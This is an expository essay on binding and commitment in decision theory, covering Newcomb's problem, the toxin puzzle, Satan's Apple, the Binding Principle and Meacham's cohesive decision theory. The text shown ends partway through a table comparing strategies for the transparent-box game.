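# Binding and self-modification arguments in decision theory: Meacham, Spohn and the AI researchers

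## Newcomb's problem, the two standard theories and the value of commitment

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose, given what she believes and what she wants. Its rival versions agree about most everyday choices but disagree about a small set of mostly invented cases where somebody else responds to what the chooser is like before she acts, for instance by predicting her choice and paying her accordingly. In several of these cases, people do much better if they can irrevocably commit themselves beforehand to a future course of action, which decision theorists call binding. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked, largely independently of each other, what its advantages imply for a person who never bound herself, and they disagree about the answer.

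The best-known of these cases is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed in print in 1969. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before she arrived, a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all of this.

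MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, suppose that the predictor has been right 99% of the time. A player who takes only the opaque box then has a 99% chance of finding the million, so her expected takings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A player who takes both boxes has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, so her expected takings are $11,000. On this calculation, one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff, and its expected payoff is higher whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

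The argument for taking both boxes is equally simple. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the player does now can change what is in the opaque box. If the million is there, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Either way, she gets $1,000 more by taking both, so philosophers say that two-boxing dominates. The time order makes the argument more vivid, but the argument doesn't depend on it, as Spohn (2012) observes in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. It requires only that the choice has no causal influence on the prediction.

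For human players, the predictor is mostly a fiction. MacDermott and his co-authors point out that AI systems are in a different position, since other agents can copy or inspect their source code.

### Two ways of computing expected utility

Both arguments fit a single formula. A credence is a degree of belief, running from 0 for what a person is sure is false to 1 for what she is sure is true. A utility is a number for how much she values a possible outcome. In these cases it is usual to let utility go up in step with dollars. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the expected utility of an act *a* as

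EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*w* : *a*) · u(*w*)

The sum runs over all the ways *w* that the world might be, and u(*w*) is the utility of each. The placeholder cr(*w* : *a*) stands for the credence in *w* on the supposition that the agent does *a*. On both standard theories, she should choose an act with the highest expected utility. The theories differ in how they fill in the placeholder, because supposing that she does *a* can mean two things.

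The first is conditioning. She discards every possibility in which she does something other than *a*, and scales up the remaining credences in proportion until they add to 1. She now takes into account whatever her doing *a* would be evidence of. Filling in the formula this way gives evidential decision theory (EDT), according to which she should choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on her performing it.

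The second is imaging, in which she discards no possibilities. For each possibility, she asks what would have happened if she had done *a*, and moves its credence to the possibility that would have resulted. Suppose *a* is taking one box. Her act has no effect on the predictor's work, so the credence of a possibility in which she takes both boxes and the million is present moves to one in which she takes one box and the million is still present. This gives causal decision theory (CDT), on which she should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence.

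To illustrate the difference with numbers, suppose a player thinks she is equally likely to make either choice and believes the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever she makes.

| Possibility | Credence beforehand | Conditioned on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million present | 49.5% | 99% | 50% |
| One box, million absent | 0.5% | 1% | 50% |
| Both boxes, million present | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
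| Both boxes, million absent | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning gives one-boxing an expected utility of $990,000, as in the first argument. Imaging leaves her credence in the million at 50%, as it was before she supposed anything, so one-boxing has an expected utility of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. The $1,000 difference is the extra thousand from the dominance argument.

The totals that CDT gives depend on what the player expects herself to do, but the total for two-boxing is always $1,000 higher. A player who is nearly certain that she will take both boxes has only about 1% credence that the million is there, so CDT values two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $10,000 for her. The evidential theorist also expects two-boxing to bring her $11,000, but disagrees about what she would get by one-boxing.

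Imaging is one of several ways to spell out CDT. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from conditionals of the form "If I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen", and imaging evaluates a similar conditional at each possibility. CDT is now a family of theories. They all recommend the better act when it is better whatever the prediction was, but they disagree about cases where each act is better on one of the possible predictions. Even some two-boxers criticize the dominance argument. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, offer counterexamples to the general principle behind it and defend two-boxing on other grounds. These differences don't matter for Newcomb's problem itself, where all of these views recommend taking both boxes.

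Both theories apply their formulas to the options the agent has at the moment of choice, using her credences and utilities at that moment. "Standard decision theory" means either theory applied in this way, to one choice at a time.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

If many people play Newcomb's game, those who follow EDT mostly win a million and those who follow CDT mostly win a thousand. Both sides accept this. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with it by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

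Arif Ahmed and Huw Price turned the taunt into a numbered argument, which Weatherson (2024) quotes in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*. They argue that one-boxing has the higher average return and that everyone can see this. So one-boxing foreseeably does better, and CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option. They infer from this that one-boxing is the rational choice. Causal theorists reject this last inference.

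The two-boxers' stock reply comes from Gibbard and Harper, who argue that if a reliable predictor rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will of course get rich, and that this is a fact about the predictor. Lewis adds in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never turned down a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose, since "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He prefers to say that the predictor *pre*-rewards irrationality, so that nobody thinks the choice causes the money to be there.

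Lewis, a two-boxer, wanted to know whether one-boxers had to accept this reply. He concluded with regret that they didn't, and he called the result a standoff. To see why, suppose the predictor changes his rule and leaves a million only for people who he predicts will choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. If the irrational choice is taking one box, then taking one box is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it and it isn't irrational after all. The same happens if the irrational choice is taking both. Nor can the two choices tie, because then neither would be irrational, the predictor would never leave a million, and taking both would be better by a thousand. The story contradicts itself because EDT counts a choice as rational when one confidently expects it to come with a large enough prize.

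Meacham is more critical of the stock reply, which he says shows little more than that CDT is consistent, since CDT will always count the acts it prescribes as rational. He thinks a better answer would give evidential theorists a reason of their own to distrust the argument from riches. Spohn is even less satisfied with the reply. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but after some decades the reply came to sound "self-pitying" and simply wrong to him. He now uses causal graphs that include the agent's own state of mind to argue that causal decision theorists should take one box.

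### The same game with transparent boxes

Gibbard and Harper did have a better answer of the kind Meacham wants. As he retells it, the player faces the same two boxes and the same predictor, except that now both boxes are transparent. She sees whether the million is there before she chooses. (The game excludes players whose dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible, such as someone set on taking both boxes if she sees the million and only one if she doesn't.)

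CDT recommends taking both boxes, for the same reason as before, and this time so does EDT. Once the player has seen what is in the second box, her choice is no longer evidence about its contents. Taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whether the second box holds a million dollars or nothing. But the predictor foresees that followers of either theory will take both, so they will usually find the second box empty and leave with $1,000. Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind whatever she saw in the second box will usually find a million dollars there.

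So the taunt also applies to the evidential theorist. Lewis's proof doesn't help her here, because it concerns what she expects, at the moment of choice, about a box she can't see into. In the transparent game she can already see whether the million is there when she chooses. She will take both boxes, even though an hour earlier she would have said that committed one-boxers do better.

In MacDermott and his colleagues' slightly different version of the case, the predictor fills the box if and only if he expects the player to take one box *when she sees the million*, so her response to an empty box is irrelevant. A player who follows CDT or EDT still takes both boxes.

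Weatherson gives a newer case to the same effect. A player sees how a fair coin lands and must announce "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin, but who reliably predicts the player's whole strategy, then guesses how it fell. On heads, "Up" is clearly better, because it pays 400 if the demon guesses wrong and 40 if he guesses right, while "Down" pays nothing. On tails, EDT favours "Down", because the demon has almost certainly predicted whichever announcement the player makes, and a predicted "Down" pays 44 while a predicted "Up" pays 34. But a player who says "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails reveals to the demon how the coin fell, so she never gets the 400 and averages 42. A player who always says "Up" gives the demon no information about the coin and averages 127. At least one prominent version of CDT, Dmitri Gallow's, recommends always saying "Up".

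Weatherson then lowers the prize of 400. If it falls below 60, the follower of EDT comes out ahead on average, although the choice on tails is unchanged and neither theory's recommendation there depends on the heads payoffs. He takes this to show that defenders of EDT can't coherently use the argument from riches against CDT. He thinks the argument measures which theory a person would have been best off adopting at the start, and neither EDT nor CDT evaluates choices on that basis. This seems right, and it also applies to the transparent boxes, where the people who get rich are those whose conduct was settled before they looked.

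### The toxin puzzle

In Newcomb's problem somebody forecasts an act. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, removes the forecast and pays for a state of mind. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day and do no lasting harm. He will pay you one million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you *intend* to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check. You don't have to drink anything to be paid: if you qualify, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your mind. (Spohn retells the story with a prize of $10,000 and a few hours of sickness. The structure is the same.)

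The intention is harder to form than it looks. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking will only make you ill for a day. So you can see tonight that the money gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. You can't form the intention while planning to drop it after midnight, since someone with that plan does not intend to drink. And if you expect to have no reason to drink when the time comes, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. Kavka thinks intentions in general are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so people can't produce them at will, any more than they can believe whatever it would be convenient to believe.

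Under both standard theories, CDT and EDT, you shouldn't drink from the vial. By the afternoon you know whether you were paid, so drinking would neither cause the payment nor give you evidence of it.

In Kavka's story, your son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests arranging to lose all your assets to your least favourite political party, or to be killed by a hitman, if you don't drink the toxin. Either arrangement would give you an excellent reason to drink, so you could easily intend to, and you would get the money as well as the illness. But your daughter, a lawyer, reads the contract and finds that it forbids outside incentives of this sort, along with hypnotists and deliberate forgetting.

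The son's advice is still sound, and it would be sound in the other cases too. Suppose that a follower of CDT hears about Newcomb's game before the predictor has studied her, and that she can bind herself to one-boxing in a way he will notice. Her commitment is then one of the causes of his prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value under CDT is $990,000 for committing to one box and $11,000 for committing to two. CDT rejects these same figures as a basis for choosing once she is in front of the boxes. The same holds for the transparent game, where a follower of EDT would also bind herself at any time before she looks. In the toxin puzzle, followers of both theories would pay for the hitman if the contract allowed it.

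Both theories approve of the commitment when it is available early enough, but once the time for committing has passed, both advise against the act it would have committed the player to. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne see no fault in this. Meacham uses the name "Binding Principle" for the idea that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. But some players had no chance to commit, or never thought of it. Such a player now sees a million dollars in one transparent box and a thousand in the other, and she knows that she would have bound herself to leave the thousand if anyone had offered her the means in time. Does that give her any reason to leave it now?

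## The view that lacking a way to commit is bad luck, not bad reasoning

On one view, the player who never bound herself has no reason to leave the thousand dollars behind. A commitment would have helped her, but she didn't make one, and now she can only choose between more money and less. If people like her end up poor, they have had bad luck but made no mistake. The fullest defence of this view is in Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), which is mostly about other puzzles. In these, a person accepts a series of offers, each attractive, and ends up worse off for having accepted them all. The three philosophers, all causal decision theorists, conclude that such a person can be perfectly rational.

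### Satan's Apple

In their central case, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take whichever she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay there, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. Eve values each piece at its fraction of the apple, so the whole apple is worth 1 to her, and expulsion subtracts 10. Satan offers the first piece after a minute and the second 30 seconds later, and he keeps halving the wait, so he has offered them all by the end of two minutes.

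Suppose Eve knows all this, and believes that her answer to one offer has no influence on her answers to the others. If she is going to take infinitely many of the other pieces, she will lose the Garden whatever she does about the first, and taking it adds 1/2 to her total. If she isn't, taking the first piece still leaves a finite number, so she keeps the Garden and still gains 1/2. Either way, she should take it. The same reasoning applies to the second piece, with 1/4 in place of 1/2, and to every piece after that. Eve therefore takes them all, even though she could foresee the outcome before the first offer. The apple is worth 1 and the penalty is 10, so she ends up with −9. Refusing everything would have left her with 0, and stopping after ten pieces would have left her with about 0.999.

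Eve wants the same things throughout the story and is never mistaken about the facts. Ulysses, by contrast, needed ropes because he expected the Sirens to distort what he wanted. Nobody predicts what Eve will do or rewards her for being a certain kind of person.

If Eve had to decide about all the pieces at once, she could rationally settle on some large finite number. Satan could still point out that each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the rest, but Arntzenius and colleagues deny that she should therefore take them all. That inference is sound for finite choices. Suppose you are choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and your green trousers go better with every combination of other clothes than any other trousers do. Some outfit is best, and it must include the green trousers, because swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. This argument doesn't apply to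 Eve, because she has no best selection. Any finite selection would be better with one more piece, and she loses the Garden if she takes infinitely many.

When Eve decides piece by piece, she can no longer choose "the first million pieces" as a single option. She can only take or refuse the piece in front of her. Whether she should take it depends on how she thinks her choice will affect her later ones. If she is confident that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. If she is sure there is no such influence, under CDT she treats her later choices as fixed and should take the piece. Arntzenius and his co-authors accept that Eve is then "rationally required to eject herself from the Garden".

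Eve might resolve at the start to take a million pieces and then stop, but after the millionth piece she is free to reconsider. The next piece will add a little to her total whatever she does later, so she has the same reason to take it as she had to take the first. The authors accept that plans can sometimes help. In a footnote they discuss Fred, who wins a prize if he says "1" rather than "0" on infinitely many occasions. If forming an intention at the start would make Fred more likely to succeed, they count him as irrational for not forming it. Their defence covers only people who have no such influence over their later selves. The influence also has to be extremely robust, as Jamie Dreier pointed out to them. If each of Eve's refusals had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of failing, she would be certain to take infinitely many pieces in the end.

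When Meacham applies the case to EDT, he assumes that Eve's answers to the offers are evidentially independent of one another. If she instead regarded her answer to one offer as a sign of how she would answer the rest, EDT might favour refusing a piece, because refusing it would be evidence that she would refuse the others.

### Why Eve has reasoned well

Someone might grant that each of Eve's choices was rational and still object to the sequence as a whole. Arntzenius and his colleagues think this objection relies on a kind of rule that could never guide anybody, because people face particular decisions at particular times. If every choice in a sequence is rational, a rule against the sequence gives the person no reason to do anything differently at any point in it. So as far as decision theory is concerned, someone whose every choice is rational has done nothing wrong.

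To make the verdict on Eve easier to accept, they replace her with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles. Each advisor decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's good. Advisor 37 is certain that his answer won't influence anyone else's. Whether the others take finitely or infinitely many pieces, Eve does better with piece 37 than without it, so he should take it. Every other advisor should take his piece for the same reason, so Eve loses the Garden even though each advisor did the best he could for her.

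Much of the argument rests on this analogy, which can be disputed. Most people think they have more influence over what they will do in a minute than over what a stranger does in the next cubicle. But the authors stipulate that Eve's present choice can't influence her later ones. If it could, then by their own account she should use that influence.

The endless series of offers is also not the source of Eve's trouble, since another of their puzzles has only two decisions. That puzzle still involves infinity, because a lottery has fixed the dollar values of two tickets, A and B, and neither ticket has a finite expected value. If either ticket is worth more than $1, the other is worth twice as much with chance 3/7 and half as much with chance 4/7. If either is worth $1, the other is worth $2. So whichever ticket's value you learn, the other is worth more on average.

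In the first round you learn that A is worth $4, and for one cent you can have B's value minus A's added to your bank account. B is worth $4.57 on average, so you can expect to gain about 56 cents by paying. The organisers then erase your memory of A's value, tell you that B is worth, say, $8, and offer you A's value minus B's, again for one cent. A is now worth $9.14 on average, so you should pay again. The two differences cancel out, and you have lost two cents for certain.

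You may remember planning to pay once and then stop, and you may see that never paying would have been better than paying twice. But you have already paid once, and you now expect a better result from paying again than from refusing. If you could have bound yourself at the start, you would have committed to refusing both times. In a variant of the case, two friends in separate rooms each make one of the decisions, having agreed to split their winnings. Both pay, and together they lose two cents, even though their interests are identical.

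Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that such people are "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They deliberately echo Gibbard and Harper's reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The reply is more persuasive here because CDT and EDT agree about every piece of Eve's apple when her choices are independent, so the evidential theorist can't blame the result on CDT.

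### The Binding Principle and what counts as binding

Arntzenius and his co-authors never state the Binding Principle, according to which counterintuitive results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham inferred it from their discussion. In a May 2009 draft, he reported that one of the three authors, speaking only for himself, had confirmed this reading, but in the published version he reports that "the authors" confirmed it.

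Elga noticed that the principle needs a restriction. Suppose a rule said that people should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't. Its advice is terrible only for people who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse it for that. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose recommendations depend only on the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts. CDT and EDT both meet this condition.

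The principle also needs an account of binding, and Meacham finds two natural ones. Being able to bind oneself might mean having extra options, each of which leads directly to the result of some course of action. Or it might mean having extra willpower, so that one does whatever one plans to do. He argues that Arntzenius and his colleagues must mean extra options, because they hold that followers of standard decision theory do better if they can bind themselves, and willpower wouldn't help such people. Suppose Eve has this willpower and follows CDT in every choice. If she plans to take every piece, she will, and she is no better off. If she plans to stop after a hundred, then at the next offer she must either break her plan or stop following CDT. If she stops following it, her success no longer shows that followers of CDT can do well. Extra options avoid this problem because she can follow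 CDT in choosing to bind herself and then has no more choices to make.

He makes the extra options precise in several steps. A *decision problem* consists of an agent's current credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. A *comprehensive strategy* is a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem. A *decision tree* starts at a single point and branches outwards. Each point where the agent chooses has a decision problem attached to it, and each arrow leading away from that point stands for one of the available acts. The *binding closure* of a tree is the larger tree that one gets by adding new acts at every such point, one for each comprehensive strategy. Each new act takes the agent directly to the end point that she would have reached by following that strategy from there on. An agent can bind herself, in the sense that matters here, if she is in a tree of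 this enlarged kind. (Meacham extends the definition to partial strategies, which settle what she will do in some situations and leave the others open.)

The binding closure of Eve's tree adds infinitely many options to her first choice, one for each finite number of pieces she could eat while staying in the Garden. None of these is best, because one more piece always adds something. Meacham therefore lets standard decision theory permit any option that comes close enough to the upper limit of 1, so Eve can eat nearly the whole apple and stay in the Garden. Since the disaster happens only if she can't bind herself, the Binding Principle implies that standard decision theory is not at fault.

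### What the principle would settle

As stated, the Binding Principle protects EDT as well as CDT, which matters for the argument from riches. Gibbard and Harper tried to weaken that argument with the transparent-box case, but an evidential theorist who could bind herself before looking would find the million. Only evidential theorists who can't bind themselves lose out, so by the principle their losses don't count against EDT.

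Arntzenius later found another way to blunt the argument, with a case in which followers of CDT end up richer. The Yankees and the Red Sox are about to play ten games, and you know that the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. You must bet on every game, on these terms:

| Your bet | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| On the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

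Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you are going to win it or lose it. (As in the transparent game, people whose dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible may not play.)

Leaving the predictor aside, a bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 on average, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. A follower of CDT effectively ignores the predictor, because he tells her nothing causally relevant to the game. She always backs the Yankees, and expects to win nine of every ten bets and finish $7 ahead. A follower of EDT takes what the predictor tells her as settled. She would rather win $2 on the Red Sox than $1 on the Yankees if she is going to win, and rather lose $1 on the Red Sox than $2 on the Yankees if she is going to lose. So she always backs the Red Sox, and expects to win only one of every ten bets and finish $7 down.

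Before the predictor speaks, though, the follower of EDT can see that always betting on the Yankees is the better policy. If she could bind herself to it, she would, and she would then do as well as the follower of CDT. Under the Binding Principle, her losses again don't count against EDT. So if Arntzenius accepts the principle, he can't use his case against EDT.

The same principle doesn't protect CDT in Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT profits from binding herself only if she does it before the predictor studies her. If he made his prediction before she was born, she can never influence what is in the opaque box. Whenever she is offered a way to bind herself, a commitment to two boxes is worth $1,000 more than a commitment to one, according to CDT. She takes both and usually leaves with $1,000, whether or not she can bind herself, so the principle doesn't apply. A follower of EDT takes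 one box and usually leaves with a million dollars.

An evidential theorist born knowing what was in both boxes would take both, and she too could well end up poor. Meacham denies that the two cases are parallel. He thinks the argument from riches has force only when a theory's followers can see in advance that choosing differently would make them richer, and still choose the poorer act. Someone born knowing that the opaque box is empty never expects to gain anything by taking it alone.

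Given the Binding Principle, the argument from riches favours EDT, which is awkward for the three causal theorists who inspired the principle. They can reply that a player whose prediction was made before her birth would never, at any time in her life, have wanted to bind herself to taking one box, whereas the evidential theorist facing transparent boxes disagrees with her own earlier self. A causal theorist can therefore still deny that the one-boxers' wealth shows anything about rationality, but she can no longer use the cases with which she hoped to persuade evidential theorists.

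A different debate concerns rules that recommend adopting some other rule. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a decision rule for a whole series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a rule to that choice. He called a rule self-recommending if it then selects itself. Meacham defines the term using comprehensive strategies. Given a set of credences and utilities, a rule is self-recommending if the strategies its followers would actually carry out are among those the rule ranks highest.

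A rule should not have to pass this test from every starting point. A woman who knows how a coin landed, but expects to forget before she can bet on it, has reason to prefer a strategy of always betting on the right side to the one her future self will follow. Someone who cares about happiness but expects to care only about money later will prefer the strategy of someone whose values don't change. An alcoholic may prefer going to the bar without drinking to staying at home, but rightly stay at home because she expects that she would drink at the bar. Meacham excludes such cases by considering only people who expect to update their credences in the standard way, keep the same utilities and follow their rule faithfully.

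Both standard theories still fail to recommend themselves in some cases. At the outset of the transparent game, EDT ranks always taking one box above the evidential theorist's own strategy. CDT ranks taking only the first hundred pieces of Satan's apple far above taking them all. These failures disappear if the agents can bind themselves, because binding gives them the results of the better strategy. Anyone who accepts the Binding Principle can conclude that both theories recommend themselves as often as they should.

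The last dispute concerns CDT alone. In a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous, Death has an appointment with a man tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and chose the city weeks ago using a highly reliable prediction of where he would be. If the man expects to go to Aleppo, he thinks Death will be waiting there, so CDT favours Damascus, but if he expects to stay in Damascus, CDT favours Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper thought this instability was what one should expect in such a strange situation. It also does no obvious harm, since the man still ends up in one city or the other.

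Meacham takes a more troubling version from Richter. The man now stands in the desert halfway between the cities, an hour from each, with five hours left until nightfall. He is tired, thirsty and hungry, and he decides where to go one step at a time. If he is still outside a city at nightfall, jackals will eat him, a worse death than the one he has an appointment for. If he follows CDT, he walks towards one city until his own progress makes him think Death is waiting there. Then he turns round and walks towards the other until the same thing happens. He keeps this up for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city.

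Meacham adds a chance that after each step the man will involuntarily take another in a random direction, so every step towards a city makes it a little more likely that he finishes there. Without this chance, a few steps towards Aleppo might not count as evidence that he will end up there, if he knows he is going to turn back. The man can foresee that he will waste the afternoon, but he does it anyway. If he could bind himself at the start to walk to one of the cities, he would, so the Binding Principle excuses CDT for the dithering. Meacham himself rejects the principle because he thinks adding options to a case makes it a different case.

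### Advice that changes once the prediction is made

The same defence can be made for Newcomb's problem directly, without Eve or her apple. The philosopher Simon Burgess made it in 2004, and the AI researchers Yudkowsky and Soares cite him in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as an example of what they oppose. They complain that, by CDT's own standards, people should stop using CDT for future problems of Newcomb's kind but keep using it for any already under way. They report that Burgess and James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, both accept this and consider temporal inconsistency rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather keep the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory endorses.

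Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, divides the problem into two stages. The first lasts until the predictor has gathered the information he will use. During this stage the player can still influence whether the million goes into the box, so she needs to commit herself to one-boxing. Burgess thinks that once this stage is over, the evidence unequivocally supports two-boxing. He argues that the high expected return on one-boxing relies on evidence the player would have only if she took one box. While she is still deliberating, she should go by the evidence she actually has, and two-boxing has the higher expected return whatever that evidence is.

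Yudkowsky and Soares describe Burgess's position as "temporal inconsistency", which makes it sound stranger than it is. Burgess advises a player to commit to taking only one box while committing can still affect what the box contains, and he advises someone for whom it is too late to take both. Similarly, many people advise buying insurance before a fire and see no point in buying it afterwards. It is still odd that Burgess wants a player to commit to an act he would advise an uncommitted player against.

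The oddity matters if the commitment is only an intention. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle and holds that in both, a person can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. That fits Kavka's story, but it also raises Kavka's difficulty about forming the intention. A player who accepts Burgess's advice about the second stage would face that difficulty in the first, unless she could commit herself in a way that didn't depend on her later reasons.

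In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that someone who binds herself in effect turns her future self into an automaton. When the time comes, she takes one box without deciding to, because she is only carrying out her plan. So a rational person might end up one-boxing, although Schwarz thinks nobody can rationally decide to. He reads Arntzenius and his colleagues as concluding that ideally rational agents *need* a capacity for binding, and he has some sympathy with the idea. But they claim only that rational people should welcome the capacity, and they deny that lacking it is a failure of rationality.

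Schwarz also noticed that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught reasoned like evidential theorists. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning supported taking one box even when both boxes were transparent, although EDT recommends taking both in that case. They were persuaded by the thought that committing to one box would make the million likely. A defender of standard decision theory can agree with that, and say that the students' only mistake was to apply it to a player who hadn't committed.

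Schwarz doubts that people would benefit from becoming committed one-boxers now in case a predictor ever turns up. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon works out what you would do in the original problem, then fills the opaque box if you would take two boxes there and leaves it empty if you would take one. Everyone does best to take both boxes in the demon's game, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks we can't tell which of the two games a person is more likely to face without knowing more about the world. A reader replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, which resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, their reputations and one another, so they may have ordinary reasons to act as a trustworthy person would. Even if the reader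 is right, he has given people a reason to become committed one-boxers, and Arntzenius and his colleagues could agree with him without changing their advice to someone who never became one.

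## Meacham's cohesive decision theory: do what you would have bound yourself to do

The Binding Principle allows a defender of standard decision theory to accept all these bad results and blame them on the agent's inability to bind herself. Meacham rejects the principle because Eve faces a different choice if Satan also offers her a way to bind herself. Standard decision theory may do well in that case, but this doesn't answer the objection about the original one.

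### The comparison with coin-flipping

Meacham supports this with a precedent from the debate about Death in Damascus, where CDT gives the man no stable advice. One reply, originally from the philosopher William Harper, is that the instability tends to go away if the man can let a chance device decide for him. Going to Damascus and going to Aleppo are *pure acts*. A *mixed act* is a probability distribution over pure acts, such as a 50% chance of each, where the probabilities don't depend on what the pure acts would lead to.

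In the original story the man has almost no chance of surviving, because Death predicts people extremely well. A coin makes him much better off, but only if Death can't foresee how it lands, in which case he survives half the time. He also goes from two options to infinitely many, one for each probability he might choose, and he needs an adjustable device and the willpower to obey it.

Causal theorists could appeal to mixed acts in three ways. They could claim that ordinary people have mixed acts available, but people rarely have a suitable chance device with them. They could restrict decision theory to agents who do have such devices, but then it would give no advice to anyone else. Or they could admit that people without chance devices face unstable choices, and say that this only shows how useful the devices are. This last defence has the same form as the Binding Principle, with chance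 devices in place of commitments. Meacham replies that omniscience would be useful too, but nobody would excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

He answers the Binding Principle in the same way. He paraphrases its defender's response to Eve's disaster as "Well, if they had access to self-binding they'd be alright." This is true, but it only means that people like Eve would be all right in some other situation.

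The defender's comparison has some merit, because if Eve does badly only when she can't bind herself, her inability is at least part of the explanation. But another theory might have spared her the loss without giving her any new abilities. If so, it is hard to see why her inability should excuse standard decision theory.

### When "ought implies can" is an excuse

Meacham thinks the Binding Principle gets some of its appeal from a weaker claim that he accepts: if *no* decision rule could avoid a bad result unless the agent could bind herself, it is unfair to blame any particular rule for failing to avoid it. He calls this a case of "ought implies can" and accepts the matching claim about mixed acts. But that claim doesn't help CDT with Death in Damascus, because EDT gives the man stable advice without a coin to toss.

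To remove the same excuse in Eve's case, Meacham needs a rule that doesn't lead her to disaster even though she can't bind herself. He proposes, roughly, that you do what you would have bound yourself to do if you had been able to. He called this "committal decision theory" in the 2009 draft and calls it cohesive decision theory in the published paper. He mentions similar rules from Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, which rely on a plan or disposition that the agent actually has beforehand.

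It is easy to find a rule that would keep Eve in the Garden, such as "Never accept fruit from Satan", but nobody thinks this rule's existence counts against CDT. The argument needs a rule that a sensible person could follow in all her choices, so its strength depends largely on how good cohesive decision theory is in its own right.

### How the rule works

The rule uses the comprehensive strategies from Meacham's account of binding. Let CS be the proposition that an agent will act in accordance with a particular one of them, and let ic and iu be her initial credences and initial utilities. Meacham defines the strategy's cohesive expected utility as

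CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(*w* : CS) · iu(*w*)

This is the ordinary expected utility formula, with a strategy replacing the act and initial credences and utilities replacing current ones. The colon can again stand for conditioning or imaging, so the theory has an evidential and a causal version. In both, the agent should perform the act picked out by a strategy with the highest cohesive expected utility.

To apply the rule, an agent ranks the strategies by her initial credences and utilities, takes the best one, and finds the act it prescribes for the decision problem she faces now. She doesn't need to have done this earlier. A player who first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already in front of her can still work out which strategy would have been best. Meacham stresses that the rule requires no plans, foresight or willpower, and demands no more of agents than standard decision theory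 does.

Arntzenius and colleagues object to norms for whole sequences of choices because people only ever face one choice at a time. This objection doesn't apply to cohesive decision theory, which compares whole strategies but uses the comparison to select a single act that the agent can perform now. Arntzenius and colleagues also object more generally to solving puzzles by adding ad hoc constraints on rationality, when the standard Bayesian conception is compelling and well understood. Meacham's formula is too general to be ad hoc in the way that a ban on eating infinitely many pieces of apple would be, but it still departs from the standard conception whenever the two give different advice.

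### The transparent boxes again

Suppose the player will face the transparent Newcomb problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The evidential version of cohesive decision theory compares these two strategies from her initial standpoint as follows.

| Strategy | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
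| Always take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

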